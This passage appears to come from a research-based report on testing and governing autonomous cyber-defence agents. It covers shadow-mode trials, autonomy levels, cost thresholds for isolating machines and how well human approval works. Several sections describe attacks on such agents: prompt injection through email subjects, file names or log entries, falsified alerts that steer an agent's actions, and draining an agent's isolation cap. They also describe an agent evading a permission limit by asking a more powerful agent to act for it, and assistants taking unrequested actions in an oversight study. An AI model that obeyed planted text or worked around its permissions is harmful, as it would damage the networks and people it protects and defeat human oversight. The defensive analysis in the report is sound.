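Moving the agent to PalisAIDE, the partly successful transfer that Hicks and colleagues mention, revealed differences in how the two environments were configured. QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make agents more robust. Its account gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the agent performed after the move.

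ARCD teams also worked with physical or near-physical systems. Frazer-Nash describes one team deploying several cooperating agents on Dstl's stand-in for the system that manages a Royal Navy ship's machinery. Another team put a "cyber first aid" agent on a drone system, and the first field trials showed successful integration. An agent must be able to send commands to a drone to defend it, but integration does not show that it chooses the right commands. Accenture was due to run the programme's first exercise with human attackers against one of its agents.

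Researchers on a smaller ARCD project gave virtual machines deliberate vulnerabilities, then tried to find and repair them remotely. The scanning worked, but it missed several of the planted vulnerabilities, and the researchers couldn't complete the full repair process in the time available. An agent that relied on this scanner would have missed the same vulnerabilities, however good its policy was.

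The programme did not settle what result would be good enough for deployment. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues had called for acceptance criteria, thresholds and specific measures of how well an agent transfers to the real world. Two years later, QinetiQ still listed acceptance frameworks as an area that needed further work. A company that wants to use an agent now has to set its own thresholds. It should do so before the tests, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a threshold that the agent has already met.

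### Shadow mode and the first live machines

In shadow mode, the agent runs on live data while the system records its proposed actions without carrying them out. Analysts then judge whether each action would have stopped an attack or interrupted somebody's work. They should write down their own decision before they see the agent's proposal, so that it doesn't influence them.

This quickly reveals an agent that acts too often. An agent that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so even if only 0.1% of them propose a needless isolation, staff would face about three a day. Showing that mistakes are rare takes longer. If the agent proposes 300 isolations and all are justified, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such proposals are mistaken, provided the cases are independent and future ones resemble them.

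A trial usually provides much less evidence about attacks. Suppose six real intrusions occur during a three-month trial and the agent proposes the right response to every one. An agent that was right only 61% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right. The organisation can get more cases by having testers attack the network during the trial, with the usual permissions and safeguards.

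Shadow mode also tests an agent's first decision in an incident better than its later ones. If the agent proposes isolating a laptop, the laptop stays connected and the alerts continue, so the agent may keep making the same proposal. An analyst may then clean the laptop, and the agent's later observations will reflect the analyst's work. Evidence about a whole sequence of the agent's own actions has to come from emulation or a limited live trial.

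The first live trial should use machines the organisation can do without for a day and restore quickly. The organisation should also decide in advance what would end the trial, such as two needless isolations in a week. A trouble-free month on 20 laptops in a training room is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on a payroll server, which runs different software and attracts different attackers, so it makes sense to add one type of machine at a time. Pausing after each addition also limits the damage from a shared fault like the one in McAfee's 2010 update.

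Some newer agents should be easier to extend across a network. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) presents agents that defend network segments of different sizes and layouts. They have a fixed-size set of actions and rely only on alerts that would be available in a real network. Their tests took place in the CAGE 4 simulator, so each new segment of a live network would still need its own trial. Later changes to the agent or the network may also require new tests.

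### Six requirements as tests

Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 experts from government, industry, academia, defence research and international law, and identified six requirements for a trustworthy system in addition to good performance. They did not set pass marks, so the tests and numbers in this table are illustrative, and an organisation would have to adapt them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Illustrative test | Illustrative pass condition |
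|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | The system can cope with changes in cyber threats | Run 100 attacks that use techniques absent from training | The agent contains at least 80 before they reach a critical server |
| Auditability | The system records the agent's decisions, actions and reasons for later review | Pick 50 actions from a busy exercise and ask an outsider to reconstruct them from the logs | The outsider can establish what the agent observed, what it did and the recorded reason in all 50 cases |
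| Directability | Operators can redirect or terminate the system | Order the agent to stop at 20 random moments, some of them during an attack | No new action starts more than five seconds after any order |
| Observability | Operators have an accurate, current picture of the network and the system's performance | Pause an exercise and ask the analysts on duty which machines the agent has isolated and why | At least 95% of the answers match the true state |
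| Security | Attackers cannot steal, leak or compromise the agent | Give testers control of one defended machine for two weeks | They cannot copy the policy, change it or send it false orders |
| Transferability | The agent works in a real environment that differs from the one it trained in | Run the same 100 attacks in simulation and on an emulated copy of the organisation's network | The number contained falls by no more than five, and needless isolations do not increase |

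It may be hard for an agent to meet all six requirements at once. Lohn and colleagues note that an agent running on the machines it defends would probably be easy to steal and reverse-engineer. Running it in a separate data centre protects it better, but gives attackers more opportunities to interfere with its communications.

The same interference could block an order to stop. The directability test should therefore include a run in which the agent loses contact with its operators, and the organisation has to decide beforehand what the agent should do then. If it stops, an attacker can disable the defence by cutting the connection, but if it continues, nobody can correct its mistakes. Continuing may be reasonable for an agent that only blocks single addresses, but it would be hard to justify for one that can shut down servers.

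### Attackers who mislead the agent

A defence agent acts on evidence that attackers can influence. If an agent isolates any server that receives a burst of failed logins, an attacker can take the payroll server offline just by producing failed logins. In the 37-machine test, false alerts that nobody had created on purpose helped make automated defenders more damaging than the attack on payroll.

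*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that make calculated changes to an agent's observations. Some only worsen its decisions, while others steer it towards behaviour the attacker has chosen. Changes that fool one agent can also fool another with a different design, so keeping a policy secret gives only partial protection.

An intruder on a real network can influence what the agent observes by setting off alerts, avoiding them, or tampering with the logs on a machine they control, though they usually can't edit the agent's observations directly. Hicks and colleagues mention FARLAND, an early gym whose attackers could manipulate what the defender observed. Frazer-Nash (2024) proposes using RL to train attackers too, partly because they might discover ways to attack the defending agent itself.

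*The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports how defenders performed against an RL-trained attacker they had not met in training. All of them scored significantly lower than they had against scripted attackers, even though the new attacker didn't tamper with their inputs. It preferred a route through software vulnerabilities, which took less time and had fewer steps that the defenders could observe.

The agent trained with noise added to its alerts still had the highest average score against the new attacker. In a separate test with no false alerts, it averaged −9,614, worse than the −6,501 for the version trained without the noise, though individual results varied widely. An organisation that tested its agents only without false alerts might have chosen the one that did worse against the new attacker.

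To test directly whether an agent can be manipulated, testers can let the attacker falsify a limited amount of the evidence the agent receives. In one run, they might create ten false alerts on healthy machines and record the most important service the agent interrupts in response. In another, they could suppress the alerts from one compromised server and measure how long the attacker keeps control of it. A reasonable pass condition is that the false evidence never causes more damage than the organisation would accept from a mistaken analyst. The limit should reflect what an intruder could actually do, because no defender can do well if all its inputs are false.

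### Replay and planted cases for language-model agents

Attackers can mislead a language-model agent with ordinary text, a technique called prompt injection. An email subject, a file name or a log entry might contain an instruction to close the alert, and the agent may follow it as if it came from the SOC.

*PIPETTE* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter the data an agent reads but not its main instructions, its task or the model. It measures how often the agent still completes the user's task under attack. It also requires the agent to complete tasks on clean data about as often as the original model did, which guards against an agent that stays safe by refusing to read anything suspicious. A SOC should separately count how often the agent obeys the planted instruction, since it could obey and still finish the user's task.

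Replaying closed incidents tests the agent on the organisation's own history. Testers give it the alerts and logs from an old case in their original order, and compare its decisions with what investigators later established. The agent must not see the analysts' notes or the final verdict. Even looking up an internet address can reveal the answer, because a database that had no record of the address on the day of the attack may now list it as malicious. Testers should therefore save the original lookup results and use those in the replay.

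The old verdict may be wrong, so a second analyst should review any case where the agent disagrees with it. An archive of closed incidents also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Like shadow mode, replay tests early decisions best, because the recorded attacker can't react to the agent.

A language model can respond differently to the same case on different runs, so testers should repeat each case. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row.

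Planted test cases fill some of the gaps in the archive. Testers harmlessly imitate an attack, or add a realistic alert to the day's ordinary alerts, knowing the correct answer in advance. An agent that closes everything as a false alarm would fail every planted attack. The cases need ordinary machine names and timings, or the agent might do well just by recognising the word "test". Someone in the SOC must also know which cases are planted, so that nobody wipes a healthy server because of the exercise.

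An agent may also do well on a test by recalling answers from its training data. Language models are trained on large amounts of public text, which can include reports of well-known attacks and published test questions with their answers. A model trained on an investigator's report of an incident may name the right server without analysing the logs. Changing the names and addresses helps a little, but the model can still recognise the incident from a distinctive sequence of events.

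Private incidents from after the model's training cutoff are a better test. If an agent solves 90% of well-known older cases but only 65% of recent private ones, memorisation is a likely reason for the gap, although the recent cases may be harder. The buyer should also ask whether the vendor has used the organisation's own incidents for training. During the test, the agent should have no access to the SOC's old tickets, where it could look up the answers.

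## Which actions may an agent take without asking?

An organisation can grant an agent authority separately for each kind of action, so that it may search logs without asking but needs approval to shut down a server. Shutting down the wrong server may stop a factory, while searching the wrong log leaves the network unchanged. If the whole agent had one autonomy level, the organisation would have to make it ask before every log search or let it shut down servers alone.

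Lohn and colleagues observe that human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval, but that an agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for a person at every step. People therefore have to authorise some actions in advance. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper, contrasts this with the usual assumption that a person exercises judgement at the moment of action.

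### Two proposals for setting autonomy levels

In 2023, Lohn and colleagues suggested a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars. The level for an action could depend on its complexity, the harm an error would do, and the organisation's circumstances and tolerance for risk. Each level could have its own testing requirements. They left open whether an emergency could justify extra autonomy and whether some actions should always need human authorisation.

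Complexity mainly affects how likely the agent is to make a mistake, while impact is how much harm the mistake does. Shutting down a server takes a single command but can stop a business from operating. Investigating an unfamiliar attack is difficult, but mistakes do little direct harm as long as the agent only reads data.

The Security Autonomy Matrix, which the security specialist Lenny Zeltser presented in 2026 through the SANS Institute, is more detailed. It is a table with one row for each security workflow, such as removing phishing emails from staff mailboxes. It divides an agent's actions into five classes by what a mistake could cost:

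| Class | Example | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching mailboxes | The data stay the same, but the agent may expose them |
| Write | Isolating a laptop | Staff can usually undo it, at a cost |
| Send | Emailing a customer | Nobody can unsend the message |
| Spend | Buying cloud capacity | The budget may be gone before anyone notices |
| Delete | Purging emails | The loss may be permanent |

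The organisation then chooses one of five levels for each class:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the agent recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- **Supervised:** the agent carries out each action after a person approves it.
- **Conditional:** the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- **Independent:** the agent acts alone and a person audits its actions afterwards.

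Zeltser considers the step from supervised to conditional the biggest increase in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action. An agent that removes phishing emails could read mailboxes without asking but need approval for every deletion. If it quarantined suspicious emails instead of deleting them, it could handle routine removals alone, because an administrator could restore any legitimate message.

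Each row also names the person who answers for the agent's actions, the point at which someone approves or reverses them, and the date when the permission expires. An agent might start at the supervised level and move up if its record is good. Two wrongly removed emails in a quarter could be enough to reopen the decision. The expiry date keeps a permission granted for a short trial from becoming permanent through neglect. But if the permission lapses during a holiday and nobody is available to approve actions, urgent requests will pile up.

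Lohn and colleagues suggest what the level should depend on, while the matrix adds definitions and makes someone responsible for the choice. The matrix's classes are too broad to settle the level alone, because isolating a trainee's laptop and isolating the payroll server both count as writes. Zeltser advises comparing how far a mistake would reach with how quickly someone could reverse it, so the organisation also has to consider which machine the agent would act on.

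Level numbers are a poor substitute for these definitions. At Level 1 on the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, the AI carries out actions after a person approves them. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale on which the AI only gives advice at Level 1. A contract for a "Level 1" agent could mean either.

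Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for the level:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is trust in the system, all between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of complexity and risk. Trust depends on how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and shutting down a server has a complexity of 0.1 and a risk of 1. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is about 0.73, which falls in the range for an agent that acts alone in defined situations. With trust at 0.9, it is about 0.95, which means full autonomy. With trust at 1, the agent would have full autonomy however risky the action was. The formula is therefore unsafe as a rule for granting permission, because a better explanation or a good record may raise trust but doesn't reduce the harm of stopping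 a factory. The paper's worked example is more cautious, with software that isolates ordinary computers automatically but waits for an analyst before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts.

### When acting is better than waiting

None of these schemes quantifies the harm that waiting can do, but a simple calculation can include it. Suppose an alert points to a computer, and the agent can isolate it at once or leave it connected until a person decides. Let p be the probability that an attacker has compromised the computer, L the damage added by waiting, and D the harm done by isolating a clean computer.

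Isolating the computer at once is a mistake only if it is clean, so the expected cost is (1 − p)D. Waiting does damage only if the computer is compromised, so its expected cost is pL. Acting at once is better when:

(1 − p)D < pL, or p > D / (D + L)

For an office laptop, D might be 200 and L 5,000, in any currency. The threshold is 200/5,200, or about 4%. For a production server with D = 100,000 and L = 150,000, the threshold is 40%.

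The agent should therefore isolate some laptops that are probably clean. Similarly, Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Medicine has an equivalent rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with L and H with D gives the formula above.

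The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to D, so a manager doesn't need exact values for either. If waiting with a compromised machine would be nine times as bad as isolating a clean one, the threshold is 10%. Even a rough ratio may be hard to agree on. *Survivor* (2019), which presents a system for recovering from intrusions, uses labels such as "low" and "high" because it assumes that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are unavailable. It acknowledges that such labels are prone to bias.

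### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the person decides correctly after the wait, and it leaves out the value of their time. If reviewers sometimes leave a compromised server connected, waiting is worse than the formula implies and the threshold should be lower.

It also assumes that isolation takes effect immediately and prevents all the damage L. If isolating the production server prevented only half of the 150,000, the threshold would rise from 40% to 57%. The formula leaves out the cost of isolating a compromised machine because the person would isolate it anyway. This is only approximately right, because isolating it earlier also makes the interruption longer.

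L depends on how quickly someone answers. If the 150,000 builds up evenly over an hour, an analyst who responds in five minutes reduces L to 12,500, and the threshold rises to 89%. The same agent could therefore reasonably ask for approval during the day and act alone at night. Lohn and colleagues note that attackers need time to copy large files and may work slowly to avoid detection, so a short wait doesn't always cause a large loss.

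The probability and the costs must also be kept separate. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm it does. Someone in a SOC could make the same mistake by using an alert's severity score as p, since a score raised by the server's value already includes some of L.

Finally, the calculation treats each machine on its own. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* supports this for a very small network with one server. It models a defender who weighs the harm from an intrusion against the disruption from responding, and proves that a threshold strategy can be the best response to an attacker. With several servers, the disruption from isolating one may depend on which others are already offline. Isolating one of two login servers may slow staff down, but isolating both would lock everyone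 out.

### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

If a wrong probability leads to the wrong choice, the expected extra cost is:

Extra cost = (D + L) × |p − threshold|

Here p is the true probability. Suppose a laptop has a 1% chance of being compromised, but the agent estimates 10% and isolates it. The expected extra cost is 5,200 × (0.038 − 0.01), or about 150. If the production server has a 10% chance of being compromised, but the agent estimates 60% and shuts it down, the expected extra cost is 250,000 × (0.4 − 0.1), or 75,000. Underestimating can also be expensive. If the server's true chance is 60% but the agent estimates 20% and waits, the expected cost is 50,000 higher than if it had shut the server down at once.

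When two decisions are equally far from their thresholds, the mistake does 48 times as much harm on the server as on the laptop. This is a good reason to require approval for the server even when the formula supports immediate action, unless the agent's probability estimates have proved accurate in the past.

Errors often arise when live alerts differ from the training data. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when only the share of positive cases changes. Suppose half the alerts in training were real attacks, but only 1% of live alerts are. If the agent estimates a 90% chance that a live alert is a real attack, the corrected probability is about 8%. Isolating a laptop would still be right, but shutting down the production server would be a serious mistake.

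An agent is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 40 of every 100 machines it rates 40% likely to be compromised turn out to be. Testers can check this by grouping the estimates into bands, comparing each band's average estimate with the share of its machines that were compromised, and averaging the gaps. But calibration isn't enough, because *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can be perfectly calibrated by giving every case the same probability. If 2% of alerts are real and the agent estimates 2% every time, it will never reach the 4% threshold for isolating a laptop.

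The same paper describes mixed evidence on whether language models are well calibrated, and cites a finding that training on human feedback can make their stated confidence less reliable and more exaggerated. Models can also differ in how readily they act. In *OpenSec* (2026), a test of incident-response agents, GPT-5.2 contained the threat at the fourth step, before the attacker moved to other machines, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before acting. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the difference suggests that changing the model could change how often an agent isolates machines, even with the same instructions. *OpenSec* also warns that attackers can plant instructions in malicious files to provoke false containment, which would give them some control over p.

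Elkan recommends setting the threshold by experiment when a system ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities. A SOC could replay past alerts with several different thresholds and keep the one with the lowest total cost. This works best for common events. An organisation with only six real intrusions in its records can't use them to set a precise threshold for shutting down a server.

### Limits the agent cannot change

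Prompt instructions are a weak way to limit what an agent can do. Sasha Slankamenac, an AI specialist at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent will probably obey an instruction not to disable privileged accounts without approval. If the rule matters, he says, the agent shouldn't be able to use that permission without an approval step. A reinforcement learning penalty has the same weakness as a prompt, because it makes the agent less likely to take an action but doesn't block it.

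An agent whose account lacks permission to delete backups cannot delete them through that account, even if it makes a bad decision or follows a malicious instruction hidden in an email. Permissions fail when they allow more than their names suggest. An agent allowed to run any script on a server can probably shut the server down, even without a separate shutdown permission. An agent might also get round a limit by asking a more powerful agent to act for it, unless the second agent refuses requests for anything the first is not allowed to do itself.

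A **mask** removes forbidden actions from an RL agent's choices at each step. Suppose the policy would shut down a server with probability 0.5, isolate a laptop with probability 0.2 and wait with probability 0.3. Masking the shutdown reduces its probability to 0 and raises the other two to 0.4 and 0.6. Hicks and colleagues cite a proposal to derive masks from each action's preconditions. For example, a restore might be available only if a clean backup exists.

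*Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) used masks to remove invalid actions from agents' choices in a simulation of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Agents earned a higher average reward because they learned only from valid actions. The experiment doesn't show that masking prevents harm, because the masks didn't remove dangerous actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a stricter version in which the agent can choose only actions proven safe. The proof's reliability depends on how well it describes the system, and few organisations have a complete description of their office network.

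A mask also fails if the inventory lists a production server as an ordinary workstation. Some implementations make forbidden actions very unlikely instead of impossible, so an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day may still occasionally take a forbidden action. A mask may leave another route to the same result, so an agent that can't isolate the payroll server might block every computer that needs to reach it.

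A cap limits how many machines the agent may isolate in a given period, so that one faulty rule can't disconnect the whole company. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because 50 copies with a cap of ten each could isolate 500 machines. In McAfee's 2010 failure, each computer acted on its own copy of the faulty rule, so only a central cap could have contained the damage. Microsoft reduces this risk in its automatic response by testing new detectors and introducing them in stages.

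If an agent may isolate only a set number of machines without asking, an attacker can use up that cap by triggering false alerts on unimportant machines before starting the real attack. Ransomware may also spread to more machines than the cap allows the agent to isolate. The agent should therefore alert a person well before it reaches the cap. The organisation also needs a separate cap for each critical service, because a general cap of ten machines does not protect logins if isolating two machines can stop them all.

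**Automatic expiry.** *REACT* (2024), a response system for vehicles, gives each response a condition for starting and another for stopping. On an office network, a block could end after an hour unless a person renewed it, which would limit the harm from a forgotten mistake. However, an attacker can wait for the block to end. The agent can also keep the block in place indefinitely by reimposing it every hour because of the same false alert, unless a person must approve each renewal.

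**Rollback.** Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how staff can release a contained device or a suspended account from the incident page. Reliable rollback reduces D and so allows more autonomy. If it cut the cost of mistakenly isolating the production server from 100,000 to 20,000, the threshold would fall from 40% to 12%. But staff have to notice the mistake first, and the isolated machine must still be able to receive the order to reconnect. Rollback also can't undo a missed deadline or recover unsaved work.

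**Stop control.** Stopping the agent prevents new actions, but it may leave existing blocks in place and may not cancel orders that other software has already received. Staff therefore need a list of everything the agent has changed, and they also need access to the stop control. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a SANS Institute warning that attackers could, in certain conditions, use the new function to disable all user accounts. That would lock out any staff who need one of those accounts to operate the stop control. The organisation should keep at least one emergency account that the agent has no permission to disable.

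### Applying the rule to four actions

The amounts in this table are examples, and each organisation would have to replace them with its own. Slankamenac recommends that business leaders decide which processes must not stop and that security specialists then configure the limits.

| Action | Cost if mistaken (D) | Damage from waiting (L) | Threshold | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a rarely used domain | 50 | 2,000 | 2% | Act at once, with the block expiring after a day |
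| Isolate an office laptop | 200 | 5,000 | 4% | Act at once, up to a cap |
| Disable one of ten administrators' accounts | 5,000 | 100,000 | 5% | Suspend it for a few minutes while asking a person |
| Shut down a production server | 100,000 | 150,000 | 40% | Ask first, after a more limited containment step |

Blocking a domain is easy to reverse, but it can affect everyone in the organisation. A newly registered domain that no employee has visited is a good candidate for automatic blocking. If attackers hide malware on a file-sharing service that the whole company uses, D might be 50,000 instead of 50, and the threshold would rise to 96%. The agent should check how many staff use a domain and ask before blocking a popular one. Alternatively, it could block only the malicious address within the domain.

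Isolating a laptop usually affects one person. Automatic isolation in Microsoft's product, which was still in preview in May 2026, covers only end-user workstations, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. When the probability of compromise is right at the 4% threshold, 24 of every 25 isolations would hit a clean machine. Slankamenac suggests that some processes can tolerate mistakes in perhaps 1% or 2% of automatic actions. But waiting for 98% certainty on every laptop would make sense only if isolating a clean one did 49 times as much harm as waiting to isolate a compromised one. An organisation that finds 4% unacceptable has probably set D too low, perhaps by ignoring the work of reconnecting people and how repeated interruptions affect their trust. It should raise D and recalculate the threshold.

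An administrator's account is harder to decide about, because both errors can be serious. An attacker who controls it may be able to create new accounts, switch off monitoring and reach every server. Waiting could therefore do a lot of damage, which makes the threshold low. But if the agent disabled the last working administrator account during an attack, there might be nobody left who could reverse its actions. If D were 200,000 for that account, the threshold would be 67%.

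*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, an example runbook, requires human approval before software disables any account with administrative privileges. It also excludes critical service accounts, which programs use to run, and executives on a protected list. Requiring approval is sensible if someone can answer within minutes. When no one can, the agent should be able to suspend the account briefly, which limits the attacker without locking the administrator out for the night. The agent should never suspend more than one administrator at a time without approval, and the emergency account must remain outside its control.

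Shutting down a production server should normally need approval, because a wrong decision is expensive and restarting may take hours. A shutdown also erases the server's memory, which investigators may need. The agent can often do something less drastic first. For critical machines, Microsoft offers more selective containment, intended to keep essential infrastructure running. According to trackr.live, it blocks particular ports and directions of traffic based on the machine's role.

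Suppose a partial block on the production server would cost 10,000 if mistaken and would prevent 120,000 of the 150,000 in damage from waiting. The block would be worthwhile if the probability of a real attack were above about 8%, so the agent could impose it on fairly weak evidence. Waiting for a person would then add at most 30,000 in damage, and an immediate shutdown would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 77%. In most cases, the agent could then wait for the server's owner to decide whether to shut it down.

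## How well does human approval work?

An approval step helps only if someone answers in time and can recognise a bad request. These needs conflict because checking a request thoroughly gives the attacker more time, but an analyst who answers within seconds may approve an action that causes an outage.

The delay from human approval matters less when the incident is slow. Although some of the experts they interviewed warned that cyber operations could become too fast for people, Lohn and colleagues conclude that because some attacks are slow, some tasks can stay at human speed and people can guide an agent throughout an attack. Recovery usually leaves even more time for approval. If rebuilding a server takes four hours, a ten-minute wait lengthens the outage by about 4%. The same wait could be far too long once malware like HermeticWiper has started deleting files.

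### Analysts who see the agent's verdict

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's trial of its own agent, which sorts emails that staff have reported as phishing. Each of 167 outside security analysts classified 25 real emails as malicious or harmless. Of these analysts, 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it.

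The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added some. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong without seeing the verdict | Wrong after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 18% | 12% |
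| Harmless, correctly cleared | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 48% | 54% |

A false "harmless" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss an attack, even though Bono had told them that about one in 20 of these verdicts was wrong. Part of the increase may come from the order of the emails, because analysts with the agent always saw the wrongly cleared email after the flagged ones, while analysts without it saw that email at a random point.

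The agent's false "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, and Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp its malicious verdicts. But analysts still accepted 54% of the false ones, and a SOC that relies on approval needs to know how many mistakes get through. If an agent had asked to isolate a computer because of such a verdict, reviewers might have stopped fewer than half of the mistaken requests. This estimate is rough because each analyst saw only one email with a false malicious verdict.

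Microsoft's product closes emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono supports this because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. Judging by the trial's figures, a human check still seems useful. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they catch about 70% of malicious emails. If analysts also read the cleared emails and caught 54% of the malicious ones, the total would rise to about 81%. However, somebody would then have to read every email, and most are harmless.

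Analysts in a working SOC seem more willing to overrule an assistant. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for a university SOC. It searched logs and drafted a report on each alert, but could not change anything on the network. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They kept at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. On 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and advised doing nothing.

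Some of these changes drew on local knowledge. The assistant was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Of these, 15 came from one rule triggered by a tunnelling service. The traffic looked suspicious in isolation, but students at this university often run such services on their own devices.

The study gives no error rate because nobody independently checked the verdicts. An analyst who dismissed too many alerts would produce the same pattern as one with good judgement. The SOC's managers also gave the tool only to experienced analysts, who chose which tickets to use it on.

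Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. Outside security, it appears weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't, and all four of those tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. People can also be too sceptical. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both military cadets and members of the public ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Ignoring correct advice in a SOC could leave an attacker connected.

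False alarms may affect performance even without AI advice. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) reports a 2019 experiment in which 51 people classified 50 alerts, each about one user logging in from two distant cities. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. On average, 75% of participants in the first group and 76% in the second classified an alert correctly. These similar results don't settle whether false alarms cause missed attacks, because someone in the second group could be right 86% of the time by dismissing every alert. The median participant also finished in under 16 minutes, much less than a full shift.

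### Approving one request after another

The security studies above measured judgements about alerts and emails. The closest evidence on people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions comes from coding and consumer tasks, so the exact rates may not apply in a SOC.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the approval prompts in the company's coding agent. Each of 1,053 paid testers had one prompt replaced with a clearly dangerous command during their session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

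The testers had none of their own work at stake, which probably made them less careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, low stakes alone can't easily explain the fall over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% if only 2% of requests were wrong. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more informative, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous. A SOC could try asking analysts to approve a short response plan instead of each command in it.

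Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes with constant approval requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving, so it should not count as evidence of growing trust. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that handle files, and in 80 of them users had switched on automatic approval.

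Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Another group first set rules for types of action and then saw 10.9 prompts on average, but their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

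Most of that group's rules required the assistant to ask for approval, and its members then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they saw. They may have felt that the rules had already protected them, but the experiment can't isolate the cause. Some of the unauthorised actions were also mild. For example, 88% of the group that had to approve every action allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

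### A day of 120 requests

Suppose an agent makes 120 requests a day and an analyst spends six minutes on each. Review then takes 12 hours of analyst time a day. If 2% of the requests are wrong, that is an average of 2.4 a day. Reviewers who catch 60% of these stop about 1.4 and approve about one wrong request a day.

The 60% is an assumption. It is close to the rate in Yan's experiment, but other studies suggest worse results:

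| Wrong requests caught | Wrong actions approved per day | Where a similar rate occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | Consumers approving every action |
| 46% | 1.3 | Security analysts judging falsely flagged emails |
| 14% | 2.1 | Coding testers, whole sessions |
| 5% | 2.3 | Coding testers after 50 or more prompts |

Reviewers also refuse correct requests. Yan's participants who had to approve every action blocked about 6% of the actions their task required. At that rate, reviewers would refuse about seven correct requests a day to stop 1.4 wrong ones. Refusing to block obscure websites might be harmless, but even one refusal could be serious if it leaves an intruder on a server.

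The daily total also does not show peaks in workload. If an attack produces 30 requests at once, a lone analyst needs three hours to answer them all. In the 37-machine test, an undefended payroll machine was compromised in about two hours. An organisation could add reviewers during an attack, but they would need to be available at short notice and know the network.

Asking for approval of fewer actions makes better use of reviewers' time. Suppose the 20 riskiest requests contain half of the wrong ones. Reviewing only those takes two hours and catches 0.7 wrong actions a day, or one for every 2.8 hours instead of one for every 8.3. About 1.7 wrong actions go ahead each day instead of one, so the change makes sense only if the unreviewed actions are easy to undo. Reviewers could also use the saved time to check the remaining 20 more carefully.

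### What could make review effective

An approval request should state the exact action, the evidence for it and the services it would affect. "Contain suspicious host?" gives an analyst very little information. A better request would propose blocking the payroll server's outgoing traffic for an hour, link to the log entries behind the alert, and warn that salary payments are due at 5 p.m. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information, typically because they showed a command but not its effects. A command to run a script can look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

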